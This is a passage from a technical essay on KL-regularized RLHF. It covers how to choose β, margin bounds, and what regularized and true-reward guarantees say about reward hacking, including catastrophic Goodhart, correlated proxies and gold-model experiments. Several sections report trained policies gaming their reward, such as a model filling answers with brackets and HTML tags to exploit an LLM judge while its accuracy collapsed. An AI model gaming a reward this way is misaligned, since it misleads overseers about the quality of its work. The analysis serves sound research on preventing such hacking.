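| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
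| 0.05 | 0.0000002 | 0.23 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the bound but cuts the bias by a factor of about 90. The bias drops sharply once e^(1/β) exceeds the reference odds of 99 to 1, which happens when β falls below 0.22. The bound does not reflect this drop because it includes the comparator's full penalty without subtracting the penalty of π*_β. At β = 0.1 the two policies are almost the same, so their penalties nearly cancel.

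But the bound has to cover every possible reward difference, and a smaller difference can cause more bias. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.36 between the two responses produces a bias of 0.26, compared with 0.004 for a difference of 1. At 0.36, the penalty still keeps the policy on the worse response most of the time, and the difference is large enough that this loses substantial reward. For any β, the most harmful difference in this example is about 3.6β, which brings the bias to 57% of the bound. This worst-case percentage rises as the better response becomes rarer. It reaches 97% when that response has probability e^(−200), so the bound can't be improved much without an assumption about the rewards.

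### How a clear margin restores the fast rate

One such assumption is a margin. Suppose that on every prompt the best responses have total reference probability at least p and beat all others by at least g, with rewards between 0 and 1. The regularized optimum then gives a response outside the best set with probability at most e^(−g/β)/p. Choosing

β = g/log(n/p)

makes this at most 1/n. The developer now lowers β only logarithmically, instead of in proportion to 1/√n, and the bias is already negligible.

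It remains to show that the learned policy is close enough to π*_β. Pinsker's inequality would give only a 1/√n rate, but it is wasteful when π*_β almost never errs. Let q̂ and q* be the probabilities that π̂ and π*_β give a response outside the best set. Merging all responses into two groups, best and other, can only lower the KL divergence. A short calculation with the two groups shows that if q̂ is more than e² times q*, then KL(π̂‖π*_β) is at least q̂. In either case,

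q̂ ≤ e²·q* + KL(π̂‖π*_β).

The divergence is the regularized gap divided by β, so it is at most c/(β²n). Substituting the chosen β gives a true-reward gap of at most

7.4/n + c·log²(n/p)/(g²n).

Apart from the squared logarithm, this is the fast rate, but for true-reward suboptimality measured against the best response. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the hard problems in that bound have reward differences that shrink as n grows, so no fixed g works for all of them.

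The margin bound depends strongly on the size of the margin g. With c = 100, p = 0.01 and 100 million samples, the general bound 2√(cK/n) is 0.0043. The margin bound is 0.0005 for g = 1 but 0.053 for g = 0.1. In the second case, the margin bound is worse than the general one and would become better only with a much larger dataset.

The argument also requires that c not grow too fast as β shrinks. With Wu and colleagues' factor, this choice of β gives e^(2/β) = (n/p)^(2/g), which is at least n², so the bound becomes useless. Ji and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm for a fixed dataset meets the requirement because the coverage coefficient of π*_β stays below 1/p. Their theorem assumes noisy rewards and separate estimates for each response, so it doesn't apply directly to language models trained on comparisons.

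A clean margin is also implausible for written answers. A good sleep plan becomes slightly worse if one sentence is vague or a tip is missing, and similar small changes can make it slightly worse again. Suppose the rewards of responses from π_ref are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For small β, the true value of π*_β is then about 1 − β, so the bias is about 0.05 at β = 0.05 and falls only in proportion to β. Choosing β to balance this bias against estimation error again gives a rate close to 1/√n. Margins are more plausible for questions with a definite answer, where a response is either right or wrong.

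### What a given β means

The optimal policy depends on r̂ and β only through r̂/β, so multiplying both by 10 leaves it unchanged. A value such as β = 0.1 can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. If a developer rescales the reward model's output to have a standard deviation of 1, the same β gives a different strength of regularization.

The Bradley–Terry model offers a natural scale, because e raised to the reward gap equals the odds that a labeler prefers the better response. If labelers prefer a to b with probability P, the optimal policy satisfies

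π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · [P/(1 − P)]^(1/β).

A small β can turn a mild preference among labelers into a near-certainty in the model. Suppose labelers prefer response a 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. At β = 1, the policy multiplies the reference odds of a by 1.5. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization in 2023, the factor is 2.25. At their default of 0.1 it is 58, and at 0.05 it is about 3,300.

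The formula also shows why the same β may behave differently when the data change. If clearer instructions make labelers more consistent, and they now prefer *a* 80% of the time, the odds rise to 4 and the factor at β = 0.1 goes from 58 to about a million. The reward model's training loss can have a similar effect. Lambert describes a loss used for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, that requires a larger reward gap when annotators rate two responses further apart. This widens the gaps for clear preferences, so an unchanged β restrains the policy less.

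Implementations also differ in how they measure the divergence. The sample code in Lambert's book samples a response from the model, sums its token log-probabilities under the current model and under the reference, and takes the difference. This is an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), though it may be negative for a single response. Averaging over tokens instead of summing divides the penalty by the length of the response. For a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 0.05 on the average is equivalent to 0.00025 on the sum, and the penalty is weaker still for longer answers. Anyone who copies a coefficient from another team therefore needs to know the reward's scale and how that team computed the KL term.

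### Choosing β without knowing the constants

A developer can't compute β = √(c/(nK)) directly, because they know only n. The constant c depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses, and K depends on how often π_ref already gives good ones. A developer who ignores K and sets β = √(c/n) gets a bound of (1 + K)·√(c/n). This is only 10% above the bound at the optimal β when K = 2.4, but seven times as large when K = 200.

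Huang and colleagues face the same problem in χPO, where the best regularization coefficient depends on the comparator's coverage. Choosing it without regard to coverage multiplies their bound by the square root of the coverage coefficient, a factor of 10 when the coverage coefficient is 100. They prove that some regularization coefficient achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but say it is unclear how to find this value from data, since it depends on every policy's coverage and true reward.

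The bound is flat near its minimum. Missing the best β by a factor t in either direction multiplies the minimum by (t + 1/t)/2, which is 1.25 for t = 2 and about 5 for t = 10. A search over values spaced a factor of 4 apart would therefore come within 25% of the best bound. When c grows exponentially, however, choosing β too small raises the bound much more than choosing it too large. For example, DPO collapsed at small β in Huang and colleagues' four-response problem and summarization test. A developer who isn't using pessimism and is unsure of the best β is therefore safer choosing a larger one.

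The most direct way to choose β is to train models with several values and compare them using fresh human ratings of their responses. Selecting by estimated reward r̂ would always pick the smallest β tried, because the expected r̂ of the optimal policy never falls as β decreases. The penalized objective is also unsuitable because it changes with β. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 ratings for each of five models, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, all five averages are within 0.036 of the true values with 95% probability, so the model with the highest average is at most 0.073 worse than the best of the five. This guarantee doesn't require knowing c or K, but it assumes that the ratings measure true reward. A second reward model used in place of people may share the first one's mistakes.

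A developer can also set a target KL divergence and adjust β until the policy meets it. For the exact optimum, some β meets any target within the achievable range, because the divergence falls continuously as β rises. The derivative of KL(π̂‖π_ref) with respect to β is −Var(r̂)/β³, with the variance taken under π̂. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the policy that meets a given target, since doubling r̂ doubles the β required. By the earlier calculation for sets of responses, moving entirely to good answers that make up 1% of the reference policy's responses takes 4.6 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy can give those answers at most about 36% of the time.

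Lambert says that researchers follow the KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value may reveal a bug. He adds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but may take more training steps to reach that distance. For a given r̂, there is only one optimal policy at each achievable distance, so the claim about overoptimization can't be true of exact optima. If it holds, it must be about the path training takes before it converges.

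Stopping training early also limits the divergence from π_ref, because training starts there and moves away gradually. In an idealized case, early stopping is exactly equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each step maximizes expected r̂ minus 1/h times the KL divergence from the *previous* policy, with no penalty for moving away from π_ref. Each step multiplies the probabilities by exp(h·r̂) and rescales them. After k steps the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·h·r̂), which is the regularized optimum for β = 1/(kh). A thousand steps with h = 0.01 therefore give the same policy as full optimization at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates such steps, but the example explains why β alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves from π_ref. In the summarization test, DPO's win rate fell with extra passes through the data even though β stayed the same.

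By the same calculation, if a developer sets the penalty to zero, the policy moves toward the responses with the highest r̂, and the number and size of the training steps control how far it moves, as β otherwise would. The theory supports setting β to zero when the reward contains no estimation error. This may be true of verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. If the checker returns the true reward, then c = 0 and any positive β only adds bias.

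A penalty can still be worthwhile if the checker is incomplete or if training on one task damages abilities that its reward doesn't measure. On the first, Lambert warns that reinforcement learning can satisfy a checking function without achieving what the developer wanted. On the second, he describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that a model's loss of earlier skills closely followed its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. They also found that reinforcement learning on the model's own responses tends to reach solutions closer to the original model than supervised training does. A developer may therefore see little forgetting at β = 0, but the divergence is still worth tracking. If the other skills matter, the reward for the new task is only part of the true reward, and a positive β partly makes up for what it leaves out.

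## What each guarantee says about reward hacking

Bounds on the regularized gap and bounds on true reward both limit the damage from reward hacking, but they allow different kinds of failure.

### How far true reward can fall

Suppose a theorem guarantees a regularized gap of at most ε. The regularized optimum scores at least as well as the reference policy, which has no penalty, so the learned policy's regularized value is at least J(π_ref) − ε. Adding its penalty back gives

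J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − ε.

If a policy's regularized suboptimality is at most ε, training has lowered true reward by at most ε. The bound gets stronger as the policy moves away from the reference, because the policy must have gained enough true reward to offset all but ε of its KL penalty. If β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) exceeds ε, true reward has risen. Developers can estimate the KL term from the model's own responses, so the only unknown is ε.

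In the earlier example with three answers, where the reward model overrates a false medical claim, training at β = 0.5 raises estimated reward from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowers true reward from 0.540 to 0.516, which is reward hacking. The regularized gap is 0.219 and the learned policy's penalty is 0.166, so the inequality guarantees a true reward of at least 0.540 + 0.166 − 0.219 = 0.487. The actual true reward is 0.029 higher than this bound because the inequality omits the reference policy's own regularized gap.

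A bound on the true-reward gap with the reference as comparator gives J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) − ε, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference. For example, a policy that gives the full plan 54% of the time and the false medical claim 46% of the time has a true reward of 0.54, the same as the reference policy's. Its gap to the reference is therefore zero, even though it makes the false claim 46 times as often. Its KL divergence from the reference is 2.73, and its regularized gap at β = 0.5 is 1.39, so a guarantee of a regularized gap below 1.39 would rule it out.

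### Rare responses

A small regularized gap also limits how often the model gives a particular kind of answer. Let E be a set of responses, such as all answers that contain a false medical claim. The limit follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function h and any λ > 0:

λ·E_π̂[h] ≤ KL(π̂‖π*_β) + log E_π*[exp(λh)].

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use the inequality to explain why the reward model may become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. They replace π*_β with π_ref and take h to be the size of the reward error.

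Here, let h be 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, and let λ = log(1/π*_β(E)). The last term is then at most log 2. Since the KL divergence is the regularized gap divided by β,

π̂(E) ≤ (ε/β + log 2) / log(1/π*_β(E)).

In the example at β = 0.5, the regularized optimum makes the false medical claim 0.32% of the time. The learned policy makes it 14.9% of the time, within the bound of 19.7%.

Developers can't compute π*_β(E) because it depends on the true reward. But if every response in E has a lower true reward than the reference policy's average for the same prompt, π*_β gives those responses no more often than π_ref does. Developers can then use π_ref(E) in the formula instead, and estimate it by sampling from π_ref.

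The next table covers responses that π*_β gives one time in a million, and policies with a regularized gap of 0.01. The last column shows the highest probability that any such policy can give those responses.

| β | Bound from the formula | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 76% |

The bound weakens as β falls because the gap is β times a divergence, so the same gap allows a larger divergence. If the responses in E are much worse than the best ones, π*_β produces them less often as β falls, which partly compensates. The bound then approaches ε/g, where g is the difference in true reward between the best responses and those in E.

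A true-reward bound implies the same limit, ε/g, if the comparator always gives the best response. With a weaker comparator, better answers elsewhere can offset the failures, as they did for the policy that made the false claim 46% of the time.

Neither guarantee therefore excludes rare, severe failures. Suppose rewards run from 0 for a dangerous answer to 1 for the best one. A true-reward gap of 0.01 still allows one dangerous answer in every hundred responses. Limiting such answers to one in a million would take a gap of 0.000001, which requires 100 million times as much data if the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

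Using a wider reward scale doesn't solve the problem. If a dangerous answer is 1,000 times worse than a poor one, labelers will still reject either one almost every time when the alternative is good enough. Their choices then provide little information about how much worse the dangerous answer is, and the exponential factors in the Bradley–Terry bounds become very large.

### High scores on the training objective

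The quantities developers see during training don't measure either gap. The table compares the training objective with the regularized value in the three-answer example at β = 0.5.

| Policy | Estimated reward minus penalty | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy π̂ | 0.648 | 0.350 |
| Regularized optimum π*_β | 0.576 | 0.569 |
| Reference π_ref | 0.560 | 0.540 |

The learned policy π̂ has the lowest regularized value of the three policies, even though it is the exact optimum of the training objective for r̂. Better optimization therefore can't help.

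A low KL divergence is more informative because it limits the harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's true reward is within 0.071 of the reference policy's. But the policy may have missed most of the available improvement. In this example, the reference policy has zero divergence, yet its regularized gap at β = 0.05 is 0.34 and its true-reward gap to the best response is 0.46.

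To connect training to the gaps, the theorems assume good coverage and a class of candidate rewards that contains r*. The second assumption fails if, for example, the true reward depends on medical accuracy but a linear reward model has features only for length and formatting. Two answers with the same length and formatting then get the same estimated reward whatever the weights, even if one contains a dangerous error. More comparisons can't correct this, because no weight vector represents the true reward.

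### When labelers reward the wrong answers

Even a perfect guarantee applies only to r*, the score that explains the labelers' choices. If confident medical claims impress labelers too easily, r* rewards those claims.

Suppose labelers prefer a confident false claim to sound advice 60% of the time. The reference policy gives only these two answers and makes the false claim 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the regularized optimum makes the false claim 37% of the time, and its regularized gap is zero. A policy with no true-reward gap to the best response makes the false claim every time. The KL penalty offers some protection because it preserves part of the reference policy's behavior when the labelers are wrong, but the regularized gap can't be used to detect the error.

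The next two results allow for this kind of mistake. Both compare the reward used in training with what people want, without assuming that the difference comes from too few preference comparisons. In the rest of this section, "true reward" means what people want.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error. They ask whether a small KL divergence ensures that a policy with high estimated reward also has high true reward. The answer depends on how often the error is extremely large.

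A random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected estimated reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref.

To construct such a policy, choose a large threshold t, raise the total probability of responses with estimated reward above t to c/t, and scale the rest down. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the expected reward. The KL divergence is approximately

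(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r̂ > t) ).

Suppose P(r̂ > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. The divergence is 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000, while the expected estimated reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with P(r̂ > t) = e^(−t), the divergence would stay close to 10 at both thresholds, because extreme rewards would be so rare that raising their probability would add about as much divergence as expected estimated reward.

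If the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value under the policy approaches its expected value under the reference policy as the KL divergence vanishes. The policy then has an enormous estimated reward but no improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to losing all the benefit of optimization, since true reward doesn't fall below the reference policy's in this limit.

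The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed r̂, the normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence keep growing, which may still allow true reward to improve. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value. Once estimated reward is very large, the policy can raise it further by making the extreme responses more extreme, and it loses little if the other responses get worse.

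They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β falls. The optimal policy weights responses by exp(r̂/β), which is the product of a factor for true reward and a factor for error. Because the two are independent, the error doesn't change the distribution of true reward, and the true-reward gap to π*_β is zero. But if the error is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the regularized gap is s²/(2β), because the policy has moved toward responses with large errors without gaining any true reward.

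Light tails aren't enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with variance 1. When true reward lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise, the error is zero. The estimated reward is unbiased at every level of true reward. But the most extreme estimated rewards come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors, since those are far more common than responses with an extreme true reward. (The paper says that expected true reward approaches 0 as one selects for higher estimated reward. It actually approaches 1, because a response with true reward near 1 needs slightly less error to reach a given total. Either way, true reward stops improving although it has no upper limit.)

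In a test of the tails of real reward models, two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the generated texts. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

Sampling rarely finds extreme values, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied the chat model would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in about 630,000 of the chat model's responses. The search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but it covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.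 Even if the rewards are light-tailed, the errors could also depend on true reward.

The theorem's case cannot occur when linear rewards are bounded. With the earlier limits L on feature vectors and B on weights, every reward lies between −LB and LB. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of κ can raise expected estimated reward by at most 2LB·√(κ/2). For LB = 1 and κ = 0.01, this is 0.14. The bound helps only if LB is reasonably small, since LB = 1,000 would allow an increase of 141 at the same κ. Any reward model with a limit on text length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded. This is why Kwa and colleagues ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the rewards over their actual range.

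### Proxies that correlate with true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that developers trust a reward function because it tracks what they want on ordinary behavior. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward function whose correlation ρ with true reward is positive over the behavior of a base policy, here π_ref. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The three-answer example meets both conditions at β = 0.5, with ρ = 0.40.

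Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy over responses from π_ref, and let Ĵ be the expected proxy reward. For a one-step choice of response, their theorem states that

[J(π) − J(π_ref)]/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref)]/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) },

where χ² = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1. This is twice the chi-squared divergence as Huang and colleagues define it.

To prove the inequality, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's average under π is at most √χ². We get the bound by subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy's gain and dividing by ρ.

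In the three-answer example at β = 1, the theorem guarantees that the learned policy's true reward is at least 0.006 above the reference policy's, and the actual gain is 0.007. At β = 0.5, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.027, and the actual loss is 0.024. The bound is unusually tight here because the error can't vary much across only three answers. Using the bound in practice requires an estimate of ρ, which developers could get from human ratings of the reference policy's responses. Estimating χ² is harder because a few rare responses can account for most of it.

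The theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward when its right side is positive, but not otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximizing Ĵ(π) − λ·√χ² with λ = σ̂·√(1 − ρ²), so a proxy that correlates better with true reward needs less regularization.

Like Huang and colleagues, they prefer this penalty to KL because it grows much faster on responses that π_ref rarely produces. The χ² penalty also heavily penalizes the policies in Kwa and colleagues' construction when the estimated reward has finite variance. With the 1/t³ tail from earlier and t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15, while χ² is about 100,000. As t grows, the KL divergence falls to zero and χ² grows without limit.

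Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for true reward. They trained five models for each setting and chose the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Method | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Base policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |

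Training collapsed without a penalty, and either penalty prevented this. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that χ² achieves a higher true reward in RLHF, although the χ² results varied less than the KL results.

### Experiments with a stand-in for true reward

Researchers can't observe true reward directly, so many experiments replace people with a stronger reward model, often called the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design in an early study of reward hacking in RLHF. According to Wang and colleagues, estimated reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the initial model, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, so they think dependence between error and true reward explains the decline.

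More recent experiments show that β and the KL divergence don't determine how much hacking occurs. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labeled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They then optimized each policy with a KL penalty, either keeping the original reference or periodically replacing it with the current policy (a "reference reset").

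In theory, resetting the reference policy should have the same effect as using a smaller β. By the same calculation as for early stopping, i rounds that each reach the exact optimum give the same policy as a single round that reaches the optimum with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to reference summaries.

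| Model | Before RLHF | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 percentage points and made little difference to the fourth. For Pythia 1B, none of the six fixed values of β tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the gold reward of the runs with resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets did.

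Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training. Between resets, estimated reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the norm of the policy gradient falls, and so does the reward model's error in predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's current responses. The next round therefore starts where the reward model is more accurate. Resets do require many more gradient steps. The result means that a guarantee for the exact optimum at a given β may not describe the policy that training produces.

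The researchers also replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the squared norm of the policy gradient. One test used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, where accuracy measures success better than a second reward model does. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format or from a small language model acting as a judge. The table shows test accuracy for two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

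| Source of reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The policies learned to exploit the judge even though it had the correct answer. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model's judge score rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early, and the model began to fill its answers with extra brackets and HTML tags. The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after.

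The KL results fit the tradeoff between bias and estimation error. The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the judge's reward was unreliable, but it lowered accuracy or made little difference when a program checked the answers. The researchers didn't tune β for these tasks, so a tuned penalty might perform closer to the gradient method. They also warn that a gradient penalty can't distinguish a correct optimum from an incorrect one that is flat.

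Wang and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), considers every reward vector within a total distance δ of the estimated one. For each candidate reward, it compares the policy with the best policy under that same reward, and it minimizes the largest shortfall. Ordinary distributionally robust optimization (DRO) maximizes the policy's lowest expected reward over the same set. For a single prompt, with the policy's probabilities π_i and estimated rewards r̂_i, the two methods maximize

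DRO: Σ_i π_i·r̂_i − δ·max_i π_i

DRRO: Σ_i π_i·r̂_i − max_i (r̂_i − δ·π_i).

DRO penalizes concentrating probability on any response, whatever its estimated reward. DRRO spreads probability mainly among responses whose estimated rewards are close to the highest. The practical algorithm adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses and increases δ with the measured KL divergence from the initial policy, but it doesn't penalize that divergence.

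The initial policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with a small reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Each method ran with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows five of the nine methods at the point where the gold reward peaked. Both rewards are given as improvements over the initial policy. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the ensemble subtracts a penalty when several reward models disagree.

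| Method | Peak gold reward | Estimated reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

DRRO and DRO reached almost the same estimated reward at almost the same KL divergence, but DRRO's gold reward was nearly twice as high. A developer who saw only the estimated reward and the divergence couldn't have told which method had the higher gold reward. The comparison uses the point where each method's gold reward was highest, so it doesn't show how well a developer without a gold model would choose when to stop.

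DRO's low score also shows that pessimism can be too cautious. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO achieves at least as much true reward as DRO when the estimated reward ranks all the responses correctly. But the ranking is often wrong where reward hacking occurs, and DRO can then achieve more true reward than DRRO. In the three-answer example, the total reward error is 2. With δ = 2, DRRO makes the false medical claim 75% of the time and has a true reward of 0.25. DRO makes the claim at most half the time and has a true reward of 0.5. Neither formula accounts for the claim being rare in the data.

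Every method in the table improved on the initial policy in gold reward. With a penalty of β = 0.1 per unit of KL, however, DRRO's improvement of 1.43 becomes a loss of 1.82, and all five trained policies score lower than the initial policy. Even at β = 0.05, none of them scores higher than the initial policy.

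## Which measure should guide alignment work

Wang and colleagues' DRRO model gained 1.43 units of gold reward over the initial policy, at a KL divergence of 32.5. It scores worse than the initial policy on the penalized objective when β exceeds 1.43/32.5, or about 0.044. Anyone who rejects the trained model in favor of the initial policy is therefore claiming that each unit of divergence does more than 0.044 units of harm that the gold reward doesn't measure.

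### The case for true reward

For a user who wants to sleep better, it makes no difference how often an earlier model would have written the answer they receive. The true value J also depends only on the model's answers.

But J doesn't measure variety, because it averages the scores of single responses. If ten sleep plans are equally good, a policy that gives each one a tenth of the time has the same true value as one that always gives the same plan. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the loss of variety under pure reward maximization "distribution collapse". They argue that developers shouldn't want a model to produce only the best text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They grant that variety may matter less in tasks such as translation. Even there, a full distribution of outputs gives information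 about the model's uncertainty, and combining several samples often works better than taking the most likely one.

A defender of true reward can reply that variety is also an outcome and developers can score it directly by rating sets of answers. The KL penalty is an unreliable substitute because it preserves only the variety that π_ref already has. Suppose π_ref gives one of the ten plans 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.185 for giving all ten equally often, but only 0.009 for always giving the common plan.

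Another argument for true reward is that β is a training device. If developers would drop the penalty once they had a complete and accurate reward, then β is a training setting like the learning rate and should not affect how a finished model is scored. The regularized gap also can't be used to choose β, because a large enough β makes even the reference policy itself nearly optimal. If a developer fixes β in advance, the gap can be used to rank policies, but developers who fix it at 0.03 and at 0.1 will disagree about the DRRO model, and the objective doesn't determine which value is right.

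The measure should also fit how people use the model. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that many applications only need the reward model to identify the best response. For these applications the regularized gap is too demanding, because it stays positive until the learner reproduces every probability in π*_β. Kang studies "temperature-zero regret", the true reward lost by always giving the response that r̂ ranks highest among those π_ref can produce. With n comparisons of responses from π_ref, the expected regret falls like e^(−cn) for some positive c. Reaching a target ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, rather than the 1/ε needed for the regularized gap.

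The theorem assumes that the best response leads by a fixed margin under every candidate reward, and the constant c in its exponential rate can be tiny. Suppose π_ref gives each of two strange answers once in a million responses. One candidate reward rates them 1 and 0, the other rates them 0 and 1, and both give all other answers the same score, which is at most 0.5. A dataset of n comparisons contains neither strange answer with probability about e^(−4n/1,000,000). Even if a single comparison with a strange answer settled which candidate is right, reducing the expected regret to 0.01 would take about a million comparisons. With noisy labels, it takes many more.

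All of these arguments depend on r* being what people want, but r* reflects only what comparisons reveal. A labeler may not notice an invented citation and can't see how advice works out a month later. Labelers also disagree with each other; Korbak and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72% among InstructGPT's annotators. A policy that maximizes r* will give up any amount of an unmeasured quality for the smallest gain in a measured one. Developers can measure more, for example by hiring experts or following up with users, but they can't list every quality that matters. The argument for regularization starts from this problem.

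### The case for the regularized objective

Writing out the KL divergence gives

J_β(π) = E_π[r*(x,a) + β·log π_ref(a|x)] + β·H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. The entropy term rewards variety. The term with log π_ref treats a response's probability under the reference as a sign of unmeasured quality. At β = 0.1, a response that π_ref gives a tenth as often needs 0.23 more reward to make up for it.

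Measuring regularized suboptimality can be reasonable because the reference policy has learned from a huge amount of text and usually assigns low probability to garbled or irrelevant answers. Xiong and colleagues add that a policy that maximizes a "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all. The KL penalty would keep such a policy close to a model that does answer questions. But people can easily notice that a safety reward leaves out helpfulness and add it, so the penalty matters more for omissions that nobody has noticed.

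However, an answer that π_ref rarely gives can be better than one it gives often. Suppose π_ref repeats a popular myth about sleep 90% of the time and corrects it 10% of the time, and labelers prefer the correction 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, the regularized optimum still repeats the myth 80% of the time, and its regularized gap is zero. The correction becomes the more common answer only when β falls below 0.18.

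Developers can respond by improving the reference, for instance with more supervised training before RLHF, but they then accept that the regularized objective is only as good as its reference. Keeping the original reference isn't always best either, since three of the four models that Ackermann and colleagues trained reached a higher gold-model win rate when the reference changed during training.

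### The regularized optimum as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues offer a derivation of the penalty from first principles. They treat π_ref as a prior over responses and the reward as evidence. One way to make this explicit is to define an event O, "the response is good enough", with probability

P(O | x,a) = exp((r*(x,a) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward for the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

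P(a | x,O) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r*(x,a)/β)/Z(x),

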